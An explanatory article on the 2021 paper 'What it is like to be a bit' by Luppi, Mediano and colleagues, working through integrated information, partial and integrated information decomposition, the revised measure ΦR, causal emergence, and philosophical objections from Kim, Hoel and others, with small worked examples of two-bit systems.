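# "What it is like to be a bit": Luppi, Mediano and colleagues on information, consciousness and emergence

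## The 2021 paper and the ideas it builds on

*What it is like to be a bit* (2021), by Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, is a paper in the science of consciousness about the old philosophical question of whether consciousness is emergent. Roughly, a property is emergent if it belongs to a whole in a way that the parts taken one at a time do not account for. Luppi and colleagues argue that some possible kinds of consciousness are emergent and others are not. They assume that consciousness is measured by integrated information, which is roughly the information a system carries as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately. They split this quantity into components and find that only some meet their definition of emergence. A system's consciousness could consist of emergent components, non-emergent ones or a mixture, so we would need to know which it has to say whether it is emergent.

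The seven authors are Andrea Luppi, Pedro Mediano, Fernando Rosas, David Harrison, Robin Carhart-Harris, Daniel Bor and Emmanuel Stamatakis. They worked at the University of Cambridge and Imperial College London, in fields that included anaesthesia, psychology, psychedelic research and the philosophy of science. The journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness* accepted the paper in August 2021 and published it on 16 November, in a special issue called "Consciousness science and its theories". In *Special issue*, Melloni (2020), one of the guest editors, had invited papers that would take stock of progress in the field. The title plays on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What is it like to be a bat?", replacing the bat with the bit, the unit of information.

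### From measuring consciousness to decomposing it

Luppi and colleagues take consciousness to be whatever a person loses in dreamless sleep and deep anaesthesia and regains on waking. This definition identifies consciousness without analysing it, which is a sensible way to begin because an anaesthetist can compare recordings from before and after without first settling what experience is. But sleep and anaesthesia mostly change how much consciousness there is, so the definition is less help with the claims they also want to make about different ways of being conscious.

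Luppi, Mediano and colleagues follow William James, who described consciousness as a stream, in treating experience as unfolding over time. So they look for its physical counterpart in the brain's dynamics, or how its activity changes from moment to moment. Information theory suits this approach because it describes a system's changing states regardless of what the system is made of. They allow that the material may still matter, since some materials may sustain the right dynamics better than others.

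Earlier work in this tradition gave researchers ways to measure how much integrated information a system has. Luppi and colleagues want to know what that information is made up of, and they explain why with a comparison from chemistry. A clear liquid with two hydrogen atoms for every oxygen atom is water, but one with equal numbers of each is hydrogen peroxide, which is poisonous. A drinker can't find out which one is in a glass by measuring how much there is. The comparison is not evidence about consciousness. Chemists can check that liquids of different composition behave differently, but Luppi and colleagues are only hypothesizing that different compositions of information go with different "modes of consciousness".

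### Mutual information, now and next

The basic quantity comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, write it as

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X), the entropy of X, is the uncertainty about X before learning Y, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose a friend reports the result of the toss. If the friend is always right, the report carries 1 bit about the coin. If the friend is wrong at random one time in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, and if the friend guesses without looking, it carries none. Mutual information is never negative, and it is symmetric, so the coin carries as much information about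 the report as the report does about the coin.

Time-delayed mutual information (TDMI) applies the same formula to one system at two moments:

TDMI = I(X now; X next)

Time-delayed mutual information (TDMI) is the information that a system's present state carries about its next state. A switch that starts in a random position and then flips at every step has a TDMI of 1 bit, because anyone who knows its present position also knows its next one. A coin tossed afresh at each step has a TDMI of zero, because its present state doesn't help predict the next. A switch stuck in one known position also has a TDMI of zero, because there is no uncertainty to reduce. TDMI captures all the information that passes from past to future only if the next state depends on the present state and on nothing earlier. Because TDMI is a statistical measure, a high value shows that the present predicts the future,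 but not that anything in the present causes it.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

A single figure for mutual information does not show how the information is divided among several sources. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition (PID), which separates it into redundant, unique and synergistic information. Luppi and colleagues explain the idea with a person's two eyes as the sources. Much of the information is redundant because both eyes provide it, so the person keeps it after closing either one. Each eye also provides unique information about an edge of the visual field that the other misses, and this is lost when that eye closes. Stereoscopic depth is synergistic information because it comes from comparing the two views, so closing either eye removes it.

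These words describe how sources carry information, whatever the information is about. If both eyes show a red apple, the eyes are the sources, the apple is the target, and the content is that the apple is red. "Redundantly" describes how the eyes carry that content. The same content could reach a person in another way, so the authors can treat the composition of information separately from what the person is seeing.

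For two sources X1 and X2 and a target Y, the PID equation is

I(X1, X2; Y) = Red + Un1 + Un2 + Syn

The four terms on the right are the redundant information, the information unique to each source, and the synergistic information. PID calls them atoms. Each source on its own supplies the redundant part and its own unique part:

I(X1; Y) = Red + Un1

I(X2; Y) = Red + Un2

In a standard example of pure synergy, the sources are two independent fair coin flips and the target is whether they match. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so each coin alone carries 0 bits about the target, while the two together determine it and carry 1 bit. If no atom can be negative, the redundant and unique atoms must be zero, so the whole bit is synergy.

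Most cases are harder than that example, because Shannon's theory supplies only the three quantities on the left of these equations, and there are four unknowns on the right. If the target is the pair of coins itself, the sources carry 2 bits together and 1 bit each. The equations then require only that redundancy equal synergy, and any value from 0 to 1 bit will do. Most people would say 0, since the coins are independent, but the redundancy function that Williams and Beer first proposed gives 1. To calculate the unknowns, researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and they have not agreed on one. This affects the 2021 paper because its target is the joint future of a system, which combines the states of several parts just as the pair combines two coins.

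PID also allows only one target, though it allows several sources, so it can distinguish the parts of a system in the present but must treat the system's future as a single whole. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) removes that restriction and splits the TDMI of a two-part system into 16 atoms. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Beyond integrated information*. *What it is like to be a bit* shares five of its seven authors with the fuller preprint that Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) posted in September 2021, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. The mathematics was still in preprint when the consciousness paper came out. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) later published a journal version, *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, in PNAS.

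### Integrated information theory and its versions

The premise that integrated information measures consciousness comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi put forward in 2004. He started from the observation that experience is both differentiated and integrated. A person can have an enormous number of different experiences, and each one comes as a whole. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, a paper on lab-grown neural tissue, gives the example that nobody sees an object's shape apart from its colour. Tononi inferred that a conscious system must have parts that do different things yet behave as one, and he used Φ for the degree to which it does.

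The theory has changed considerably since then. In 2008, David Balduzzi and Tononi gave Φ a dynamical form, in a version now called IIT 2.0. IIT 3.0 followed in 2014 with measures of cause and effect. Luppi and colleagues already refer to an IIT 4.0, citing a 2020 paper, but Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published the full statement, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, only in 2023.

Luppi and colleagues go back to version 2.0 because it is the last version that stays within Shannon's information theory. PID and ΦID decompose Shannon information, so they do not fit the later measures.

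Luppi and colleagues use a practical version of the IIT 2.0 measure that Adam Barrett and Anil Seth published in 2011. It is based on the states the system actually visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Balduzzi and Tononi's original 2008 measure is based on what would follow if the system were put into every possible state with equal probability. Luppi and colleagues object in a footnote that this approach is undefined for many systems of interest, and that nobody can reliably estimate from data what a brain would do in states it hardly ever visits.

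That choice makes the measure usable on brain recordings but moves it further from IIT 4.0, the current version of the theory from Tononi's group. Albantakis and colleagues insist that information must be relative to the system's current state and that the calculation must weight possible states equally, because consciousness exists for the system itself and doesn't depend on an observer's statistics. Barrett and Seth's measure averages over states and uses observed frequencies. Results about their measure therefore don't automatically apply to IIT 4.0, and a defender of the current theory could accept all the mathematics in the 2021 paper but deny that it concerns consciousness.

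### Whole-minus-sum Φ

The practical measure has the name whole-minus-sum Φ, which is also a fair description of how to calculate it. Take the TDMI of the whole system and subtract the TDMI of each part:

Φ = I(X now; X next) − [I(part 1 now; part 1 next) + I(part 2 now; part 2 next)]

A system with more than two parts can be cut in several ways, and the usual rule is to choose the cut across which the parts are least integrated. The following systems have two parts of one bit each, so there is only one way to cut them. Each bit is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, and all figures are in bits.

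| System | TDMI of the whole | TDMI of part 1 | TDMI of part 2 | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bits, each keeping its value | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent bits that swap values at every step | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bits that always match, each keeping its value | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Zero is the desired score for two bits that don't affect each other, since they are not integrated. The swapping bits score 2 because each bit's next value depends entirely on the other bit, so neither bit's current value predicts its own next value. That system never combines the two bits, so moving information from one part to another is enough for a high score.

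The matching bits are copies of each other, so together they hold only one bit of information. Each predicts its own future perfectly, so the formula subtracts that bit twice and gives −1. Mediano and colleagues trace such negative results to this double-counting of redundancy, which lets the parts add up to more than the whole. The arithmetic is correct, but a negative value is very awkward for a measure of consciousness, because a system can hardly have less than no integration or less than no consciousness.

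In their 2018 comparison of measures, Mediano and colleagues suggest a gentler reading of Φ as "net synergy", the balance between synergy and redundancy, which is negative when redundancy dominates. They point out that a positive Φ shows that the whole predicts the future better than the parts do, but a zero or negative Φ does not show the reverse, because a system could have plenty of synergy and even more redundancy to cancel it. This reading keeps the formula useful as a description of dynamics but does little to justify using it to measure a level of consciousness.

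The negative value results partly from the move to observed frequencies. The systems in the first and third rows of the table have the same mechanism, in which each bit keeps its value. Balduzzi and Tononi's procedure would start both systems in all four possible states and give both a Φ of 0. The third row is negative only because that system, when it runs undisturbed, visits just two of the four states.

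A second way to adapt the 2008 formula to observed data is, in effect, to add back the information that the parts share at a single moment. This turns the −1 into 0, and the result can never be negative. But it also counts correlations that have nothing to do with change over time. Two bits that both copy one fresh coin toss at every step would score 1, although their present state doesn't help predict their future states. Luppi and colleagues instead use ΦID to identify the redundancy that the original formula subtracts, and add it back to get a revised measure, ΦR.

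### What the authors assume

Luppi and colleagues assume, without proof, that it is possible and meaningful to quantify consciousness by the integrated information of some suitably chosen neural dynamics. They say that the right scale in space and time for measuring it has yet to be found. All their conclusions about consciousness depend on this assumption. If it is false, the decomposition is still valid as mathematics about systems with parts, but it is no longer connected to experience.

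Luppi, Mediano and colleagues choose not to adopt the rest of IIT. They stay agnostic on whether integrated information is identical with consciousness or merely goes along with it. Albantakis and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a system. Such an identity would explain what consciousness is, but integrated information could serve as a measure of consciousness simply by rising and falling with it, as a thermometer reading does with temperature.

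The restraint is useful given IIT's reputation, because Luppi, Mediano and colleagues do not have to defend an identity they never assert. More than 100 academics have accused the theory of being pseudoscience, an accusation Gomez-Marin and Seth critically examine in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (2025). A large group of researchers then argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025) that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. The 2021 paper cannot avoid the dispute entirely, though, because it still needs Φ, or something close to it, to track conscious level, and that claim about consciousness requires evidence.

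Two philosophical terms help explain what accepting the premise commits someone to. Physicalism is the view that everything, including minds, is physical or depends wholly on what is physical. A higher-level feature supervenes on a system if it cannot differ unless the system's state at that moment also differs. Luppi and colleagues express supervenience mathematically by requiring the feature to be a function of the system's present state. For example, the parity of the matching bits, which is whether the number of 1s is even, supervenes on them because their values determine it.

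## The formal argument that consciousness may or may not be emergent

ΦID applies PID's four categories to the future as well as the present, so it can isolate the redundancy that whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts twice.

### Sixteen ways to carry information forward

In a system of two parts, information about the next state can be redundant between the parts, unique to part 1, unique to part 2, or synergistic. At the next step, the system can carry that information in any of the same four ways. ΦID splits the TDMI into these 16 combinations, called atoms. The atom Un1→Un2, for example, is information that only part 1 holds now and only part 2 holds next.

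| Now | Next: redundant | Next: unique to part 1 | Next: unique to part 2 | Next: synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | storage | erasure | erasure | upward causation |
| Unique to part 1 | copying | storage | transfer | upward causation |
| Unique to part 2 | copying | transfer | storage | upward causation |
| Synergistic | downward causation | downward causation | downward causation | causal decoupling |

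The labels mostly follow the 2021 preprint, in which Mediano and colleagues class the bottom-right atom as a kind of storage. "Causation" is a loose term here, because the atoms describe only what predicts what unless an experimenter has set the system's states by intervening.

Calculating the 16 atoms takes 16 equations. Mutual information supplies nine, and a PID redundancy rule supplies six more, three for predicting the future from the present and three for inferring the present from the future. The last equation needs a value for Red→Red, the information that both parts hold now and both hold at the next time step. Mediano and colleagues call the formula for this overlap a double-redundancy function, and ΦID does not specify which one to use.

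### From Φ to ΦR

Whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts what each part predicts about its own future. For part 1, that is

I(part 1 now; part 1 next) = Red→Red + Red→Un1 + Un1→Red + Un1→Un1

No synergy appears, because nobody can read synergistic information from one part. Part 2 has a matching list of four, and Red→Red is on both lists. Subtracting the two lists from the TDMI removes six atoms completely. It also takes away Red→Red twice, although the TDMI contains it only once. Ten atoms remain:

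Φ = (seven atoms with synergy at either end) + Un1→Un2 + Un2→Un1 − Red→Red

Φ is therefore negative whenever Red→Red is larger than the sum of the other nine atoms. The revised measure, ΦR, adds Red→Red back, leaving only the nine atoms with a plus sign.

In the 2025 journal version, Mediano and colleagues compared the two measures in a computer model of the whole brain. As they increased the coupling between regions, Φ fell sharply below zero near the setting at which the model best fits data from awake people, while ΦR peaked there. ΦR thus behaved as one would want a measure of consciousness to behave, although only in simulated activity.

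### Emergence as prediction

The argument uses the definition of emergence from *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020). A feature that supervenes on a system's present state is causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no part carries on its own.

It can seem impossible for the parts to fix a feature that predicts more than they do. There is no contradiction, because the definition compares the feature with the parts one at a time. All the parts together always predict at least as much as the feature. (Rosas and colleagues also define stricter versions, which compare the feature with pairs of parts or larger groups.)

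Their main theorem is that a system can have a causally emergent feature if and only if its parts carry synergistic information about its future. A researcher can therefore look for synergy without first guessing which feature might be emergent. The amount of synergy also sets an upper limit on how emergent any feature can be.

For someone who does have a feature in mind, Rosas and colleagues offer a simpler test:

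Ψ = I(feature now; feature next) − the sum of I(part now; feature next) over all parts

If Ψ is positive, the feature is causally emergent. If it is zero or negative, the test is inconclusive, because redundancy among the parts can hide emergence. They tried the test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. They sent small moving patterns towards each other on a 225-cell grid and used the types of pattern present as the feature. Ψ was 0.58, so the feature was causally emergent.

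Rosas and colleagues distinguish two forms of causal emergence. In downward causation, which corresponds to the three atoms that run from synergy to information a single part holds, the feature predicts the future of an individual part. In causal decoupling, which corresponds to Syn→Syn, it predicts a later collective feature through information that no single part holds at either moment.

All four of these atoms belong to ΦR, which also contains five that are not emergent. Two of those five are transfer, and the other three are upward causation, in which the information starts in a form that a single part can supply and ends as synergy.

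### The premises and the conclusion

With these definitions in place, the argument of Luppi and colleagues is short:

1. ΦR measures how conscious a system is.
2. ΦR is the sum of nine atoms, and a system needs only one of them to have a positive ΦR.
3. Only four of the nine atoms, those that start as synergy, are causally emergent.
4. Some possible systems have only emergent atoms in their ΦR, some have only non-emergent ones, and some have both.

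Consciousness can therefore be emergent but does not have to be. Luppi and colleagues conclude that the old question of whether consciousness is emergent was underspecified.

The first premise is their opening assumption about consciousness. The third follows from the definitions. For the second, they point out that neither IIT nor ΦID requires a conscious system to have all nine atoms. That is true, but it gives us little reason to think that a system with one atom would be conscious. The fourth premise needs examples.

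### Four systems with two parts

The smallest examples have two parts of one bit each. Every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and in systems A, B and C the two bits are independent at the start. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. All figures are in bits.

| System | TDMI | Φ | ΦR | Atoms present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Parity stays the same with probability 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | Syn→Syn |
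| B. Part 1 becomes the XOR of both parts; part 2 becomes a fresh coin toss | 1 | 1 | 1 | Syn→Un1 |
| C. The parts swap values | 2 | 2 | 2 | Un1→Un2, Un2→Un1 |
| D. Both parts hold the same lasting bit | 1 | −1 | 0 | Red→Red |

System A is the first example in the paper by Rosas and colleagues, with two parts and a probability filled in. At each step the system moves at random to one of the two states with the required parity. Each part is therefore a fair coin, whatever the parity, so neither part alone predicts anything. The present parity predicts the next one correctly nine times in ten. This leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the next parity, so the present parity provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about it. This is pure causal decoupling, because a collective feature predicts its own future but nothing about either part.

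In system B, the two parts together determine the next value of part 1, but neither does so alone, so the one bit of information is all downward causation. In system C, where the bits swap values, all the information is transfer. Φ is negative for system D, the pair of matching bits, but adding back the one bit of Red→Red brings ΦR to 0.

If ΦR measures consciousness, A and B have emergent consciousness, C has non-emergent consciousness and D has none. C also has the highest ΦR, which is hard to accept for a system of two bits that swap places.

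### The ΦR-ing ratio

Two systems can have the same ΦR but different total amounts of information, so Luppi and colleagues also divide ΦR by TDMI. They call the result the ΦR-ing ratio and interpret it as a system's efficiency in turning information into consciousness. Systems A, B and C each have a ratio of 1, and D has a ratio of 0.

If each part of system A also gets a private bit that never changes, the TDMI rises by 2 bits to 2.531. Each part predicts its own private bit perfectly, so the formula subtracts those 2 bits and ΦR stays at 0.531. The ratio of ΦR to TDMI drops from 1 to 0.531/2.531, or about 0.21.

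Luppi and colleagues recommend the ratio partly because it falls as redundancy rises. But the private bits lower it just as much as duplicated information would, even though they are not redundant. An observer therefore cannot tell from a low ratio whether a system is duplicating information or storing it. Describing the ratio in terms of efficiency also implies that stored information is waste, although an animal presumably needs a memory. Luppi and colleagues do leave open whether the information outside ΦR might be "preconscious".

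### How much depends on the redundancy rule

System C is less secure than the table suggests, because its atoms depend on the choice of redundancy rule. One popular choice is the minimum-mutual-information rule, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two amounts that the sources carry about the target. In the swap, each part carries 1 bit about the pair's next state, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy. Neither part then has any unique information, and the last of the 2 bits must be synergy:

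2 = 1 (redundant) + 0 + 0 + 1 (synergistic)

A rule that gives independent sources no redundancy produces a different result:

2 = 0 + 1 (unique to part 1) + 1 (unique to part 2) + 0

So the same two bits can have an emergent feature under one rule but not the other. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that the minimum rule can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources. They accept the rule as standard for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables but warn that it may not suit other variables, which include bits.

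The Ψ test agrees with the minimum rule here. Swapping two bits never changes their parity, so the present parity carries 1 bit of information about the next parity, while each part alone carries none. Ψ is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the parity is causally emergent and, by the theorem, the system must have some synergy. A rule that assigns the swap no synergy must break one of the conditions that Rosas and colleagues need for their results. Either way, the swap is a poor example of consciousness without emergence.

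A simpler system does the job. Let part 1 be a fresh coin toss at every step, and let part 2 take the value that part 1 has just had. TDMI and ΦR are both 1 bit. Part 1 supplies all the information and part 2 supplies none, so there is nothing for the two to share or to combine. In the supplement to their preprint, Mediano and colleagues prove that this one-way copy contains only transfer under any rule that meets three conditions:

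- Overlap never shrinks on moving up ΦID's ordering of the atoms, from redundancy towards synergy.
- Double redundancy is never negative.
- Redundancy never exceeds what either source carries.

They give similar proofs for system B and for a version of system A that always preserves parity. The fourth premise therefore still holds, with the one-way copy as its non-emergent case.

The choice of rule still matters for anything more complicated, and Mediano and colleagues discuss it in the journal version. They accept that some of the properties people want from a redundancy rule are incompatible, so no rule is best for every purpose. They compare choosing a rule to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, where a researcher relies on knowledge of the subject and checks whether the results hold up under other choices. This is sensible advice for data analysis, but the comparison is limited because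 more data will often make a prior matter less, whereas we already know everything about the swap and the two rules still disagree.

Mediano and colleagues also stress that the list of atoms inside Φ is the same under every rule, so the third premise does not depend on the choice of rule. But the list does not show which atoms a given system has. They also calculated ΦR under two different rules for 1,053 sets of recordings and simulations, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95. This is good evidence that the total is robust, at least with the Gaussian methods they used. The emergence argument is about the total's composition, though, which can differ between rules even when the total does not. In the swap, both rules above give a ΦR of 2 but different values for the synergy.

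### Can ΦR be negative?

Luppi and colleagues describe ΦR as "guaranteed to be non-negative" because it is a sum of synergy and transfer atoms. This assumes that the atoms themselves are not negative, or at least that the negative ones never outweigh the rest. The axioms of ΦID do not ensure it. Solving the 16 equations for the swap under the minimum rule gives these values:

| Atoms | Value of each, in bits |
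|---|---|
| Un1→Un2, Un2→Un1 | 1 |
| Red→Syn, Syn→Red | 1 |
| Syn→Syn | 2 |
| Un1→Syn, Un2→Syn, Syn→Un1, Syn→Un2 | −1 |
| The other seven | 0 |

They add up to 2, as they should, but it is hard to say what −1 bit of downward causation would be.

For the minimum rule the guarantee nevertheless holds, for a different reason. The rule sets Red→Red to the smallest of the four amounts of information that one part now carries about one part next. The chain rule for mutual information implies that

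TDMI ≥ I(part 1 now; part 1 next) + I(part 2 now; part 2 next) − I(part 1 now; part 2 next)

The same is true if the parts are swapped in the last term. Φ can therefore never be further below zero than the size of either cross-term. It also can't be further below zero than the amount either part predicts about itself, because the whole predicts at least as much as each part. Adding back the smallest of these four quantities always makes the total non-negative. Under another rule, ΦR is non-negative only if the double redundancy is at least as large as the shortfall in Φ.

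Luppi and colleagues link emergence to consciousness by reasoning that any system with causal decoupling would be conscious, because causal decoupling is one of the atoms in ΦR. That follows only if negative atoms in ΦR can't cancel it. Two light switches in different houses are a counterexample. Each is equally likely to be on or off, and nobody ever touches them. They don't interact, and their Φ and ΦR are both 0. But their parity never changes and neither switch alone predicts it, so Ψ is 1 and the parity counts as causally emergent. Under the minimum rule, the causal decoupling atom, Syn→Syn, is 2 bits, and negative atoms cancel it exactly.

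So a system can have an emergent feature with no integrated information. The main conclusion still holds, because it needs only examples of emergent and non-emergent ΦR. But the example suggests that the definition of emergence is very permissive, since the switches do not interact. The definition also depends on how an observer divides the system into parts, which affects what the result means for physicalism.

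### Is it fair to leave out transfer?

Critics of IIT have long pointed to simple artificial systems that have high Φ but hardly seem conscious. Luppi and colleagues observe that most of these counterexamples contain only transfer and no synergy. They suggest that before ΦID, people had to give up either Φ or the intuition that such systems are not conscious. Now anyone who shares the intuition can adopt a version of Φ that excludes transfer and try to justify it. Luppi and colleagues do not adopt this version themselves, and they compare excluding transfer to removing negative redundancy from Φ.

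The two repairs seem rather different. Φ counted the same information twice, which is a mistake whichever systems one thinks are conscious. Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic of transfer. If the only reason to drop transfer is that including it gives unwelcome answers, critics can never refute the measure with a counterexample, because its defenders can always drop another atom. Luppi and colleagues even suggest choosing combinations of atoms "to suit specific theoretical needs", and nine atoms allow 511 combinations.

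A better reason to exclude transfer is that integration ought to mean combining information, and moving a bit combines nothing. A defender of the transfer-free measure could say this without first deciding which systems are conscious. But the measure would still give system B a full bit, and one XOR gate beside a coin toss is no more plausibly conscious than a one-way copy. Removing transfer deals with most of the published counterexamples but not with the intuition behind them that very simple systems are not conscious.

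The main conclusion would still hold after the change. Consider a system in which part 1 is again a fresh coin toss at each step, but part 2 now shows whether the new toss differs from the last one. Part 1's present value then determines the parity of the next state, although it doesn't predict the next value of either part separately. ΦR is 1 bit, all of it upward causation, so this system has non-emergent integrated information without any transfer.

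However, a narrower measure of integrated information would change the answer. Mediano and colleagues' preprint analyses one such alternative, ψ, which consists of exactly the four atoms that start as synergy. If ψ measured consciousness, every conscious system would be emergent by definition. The claim that consciousness need not be emergent therefore depends on counting transfer or upward causation as integration, and the mathematics does not determine whether we should.

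## What the account means for physicalism, and how philosophers have responded

Luppi and colleagues define an emergent feature as one that supervenes on the state of the system yet predicts things that no part predicts. Philosophers have long doubted that a feature can depend completely on a system's parts and still have any effects of its own.

### The exclusion problem

Suppose someone feels a pain and pulls their hand away. If the pain supervenes on the state of the brain, the brain state determines whether there is a pain. But the same brain state also seems enough to make the hand move, so it is hard to see what the pain contributes. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and later work. He assumed that any physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and that events do not routinely have two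 separate sufficient causes. It follows that the pain either is identical to the physical cause or does not make the hand move.

Mark Bedau made a similar complaint about emergence in general. He called the idea of a property that depends on a system's parts but has irreducible causal powers "uncomfortably like magic".

Luppi and colleagues answer that a feature can meet both requirements because they concern different relations. Supervenience relates the feature to the parts at a single instant, while emergence relates the feature now to the system later. Rosas and colleagues had already given this answer, and called it a tentative solution.

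The requirements are consistent because Luppi and colleagues compare a feature with each part alone, whereas Kim compares it with the complete physical state. Time doesn't explain the consistency, since the pain in Kim's argument also depends on the brain at one moment and is supposed to move the hand at the next.

In the parity system, where two bits keep the same parity with probability 0.9, the pair carries 0.531 bits of information about the next state, the same amount as its parity. The parity can never carry more than the pair. Rosas and colleagues build this limit into their definition of supervenience, under which someone who knows the complete present state learns nothing more about the future from a supervenient feature.

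Stricter versions of emergence have the same limit. If 100 bits keep their parity in this way, any 99 of them predict nothing, but all 100 together predict as much as the parity does. The limit also applies to downward causation. When the parity of two bits determines the next value of part 1, the two bits together also determine it, and an engineer would build the system by wiring both of them to an XOR gate.

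The account is therefore compatible with physicalism, and Kim's argument still applies to the parts taken jointly. A physicalist can reply that a pain is some joint activity of neurons, so it causes whatever that activity causes. This reply is reasonable, but Kim's argument already allows it, and it doesn't require ΦID.

### Prediction and causation

For purely observational data, Rosas and colleagues use "causal" in a loose sense associated with the economist Clive Granger, in which a cause is something that helps predict what happens next. By that standard, swimwear sales in June could count as a cause of air-conditioner sales in July, even though one doesn't influence the other. The example comes from Hoel's *a primer on causal emergence*.

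In *Greater than the parts*, a 2021 review, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues deny that the approach belongs to Granger's school. The formulas need only the joint probabilities of present and future states. If an experimenter obtains these by setting the present states, and some further conditions hold, the results describe the effects of interventions, which is what the computer scientist Judea Pearl means by causation. They add that the Granger and Pearl readings agree when researchers have measured every relevant variable, so the limitation lies in the measurement rather than the theory.

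That defence is fair, but nobody measures every relevant variable in a brain, so results from ordinary recordings are about prediction. Even perfect interventions would not answer Kim, since no one can change the parity without changing a bit.

### Neither strong nor weak emergence

Philosophers usually distinguish strong from weak emergence. David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the facts about it, even in principle, from the facts about the lower level. Bedau calls behaviour weakly emergent if it follows from the parts but can be derived only by simulating every step.

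Rosas and colleagues say their theory fits neither definition. It is unrelated to Chalmers's because it concerns predictive power, not whether anyone can explain the feature. It differs from the other definition because it counts the parity system as emergent, although a one-line rule describes that system and no simulation is needed.

This limits what the 2021 paper can settle. Luppi and colleagues offer it as a principled answer to the long dispute over consciousness and emergence, but much of that dispute is about Chalmers's question of whether someone who knew all the physical facts could work out what an experience is like. Philosophers on either side of that question can accept all 16 atoms and the whole argument about ΦR.

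Several non-physicalist views also remain open. Property dualists hold that experiences are non-physical properties which laws of nature tie to physical states. Under such laws, experience would be a function of the brain's state and so would meet the formal definition of supervenience, even though physicalism was false. Negro (2022), in *Emergentist Integrated Information Theory*, lists property dualism among the views compatible with his reading of IIT, along with a minimal physicalism and some forms of neutral monism, on which the basic stuff of the world is neither physical nor mental. The 2021 paper is compatible with all of these, and with panpsychism (the view that consciousness is present even in very simple things), because ΦID deals only with states and their probabilities.

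A soul that altered the brain's behaviour in ways the complete brain state did not predict would not supervene on the brain, so it would fall outside the theory. Rosas and colleagues also need the supervenience requirement for a practical reason. Without it, any series whose past predicts its future would pass their Ψ test for emergence, and the tides in a distant harbour, for example, would count as an emergent feature of someone's brain.

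### Hoel's rival account

Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence, which he introduced with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013, is more ambitious because it holds that a large-scale description of a system can have more effective information than the complete small-scale one. Effective information is the mutual information between the system's present and next states when an experimenter puts the system into each possible present state equally often.

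Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, explains the theory with a system of eight states. Each of the first seven leads at random to one of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. Grouping the seven into one state leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. This raises effective information from 0.54 bits to 1 bit, or from 0.18 to 1 as a share of the maximum possible.

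The extra information comes from how Hoel's method sets the odds. If all eight states are equally likely, the system is in the eighth state one time in eight, and the two-state description carries 0.54 bits about its own future, exactly as much as the full description. The figure reaches 1 bit only because the method instead treats the two large states as equally likely.

Rosas and colleagues point out that a coarse description can never score higher than a detailed one if both use the same distribution. They also object that Hoel's method may count transitions that the system never makes, and that it requires exact knowledge of the small-scale rules. Luppi and colleagues set Hoel's theory aside because it depends on interventions and theirs does not, though they suggest that later work might combine the two.

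Dewhurst objects on philosophical grounds that any intervention on a large-scale state is also an intervention on the small-scale state beneath it, so there is no reason to think that new causal powers appear at the higher level. On this view, Hoel has found a way to identify the most informative description. Dewhurst compares such descriptions to what Daniel Dennett calls "real patterns", regularities that exist objectively and let an observer predict a system without tracking every detail. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson defends a similar view, that causal emergence restates the ordinary scientific worldview and adds nothing fundamentally new.

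These criticisms also apply to parity, but they are less serious there. Luppi and colleagues claim only that an emergent feature predicts more than any single part does, which is true of parity.

Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, bring the rival theory closer to PID. They accept that the total mutual information cannot rise at a larger scale, but argue that redundant information can become synergistic. In one example, they built an XOR gate out of simpler gates. Treating the network as a single gate reduced the mutual information from 2.5 bits to 1 bit, but raised its synergy score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.52 to 0.83.

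To show that this was not just due to losing the redundant part, they took 200 random three-element systems and split elements into duplicates with the same inputs and outputs, which kept the total information constant. All 200 were more synergistic before the split. Duplication obviously adds redundancy, so the direction of the result is not very surprising. But it shows that the amount of synergy can depend on the level of description even when the total information does not.

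### The same system in other words

Synergy can also depend on which variables someone chooses at a single level. The parity system, for example, can be described with "parity" and "part 1" as its two parts. This loses no information, because the parity and part 1 together determine part 2. The current parity still predicts the next one correctly nine times in ten, and part 1 is still a fresh coin toss at every step.

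| Parts | TDMI | What each part predicts about itself | Synergy | ΦR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 and part 2 | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Parity and part 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the figures are in bits. In the second description a single part stores all the information, so ΦR is zero.

Redescribing a system with different variables can also raise ΦR from 0. For example, a system might consist of a switch that usually stays where it is and a coin that someone tosses at every step. If the two variables are the switch and the coin, ΦR is 0. If they are the coin and whether the coin matches the switch, the pair behaves exactly like the original parity system and ΦR is 0.531.

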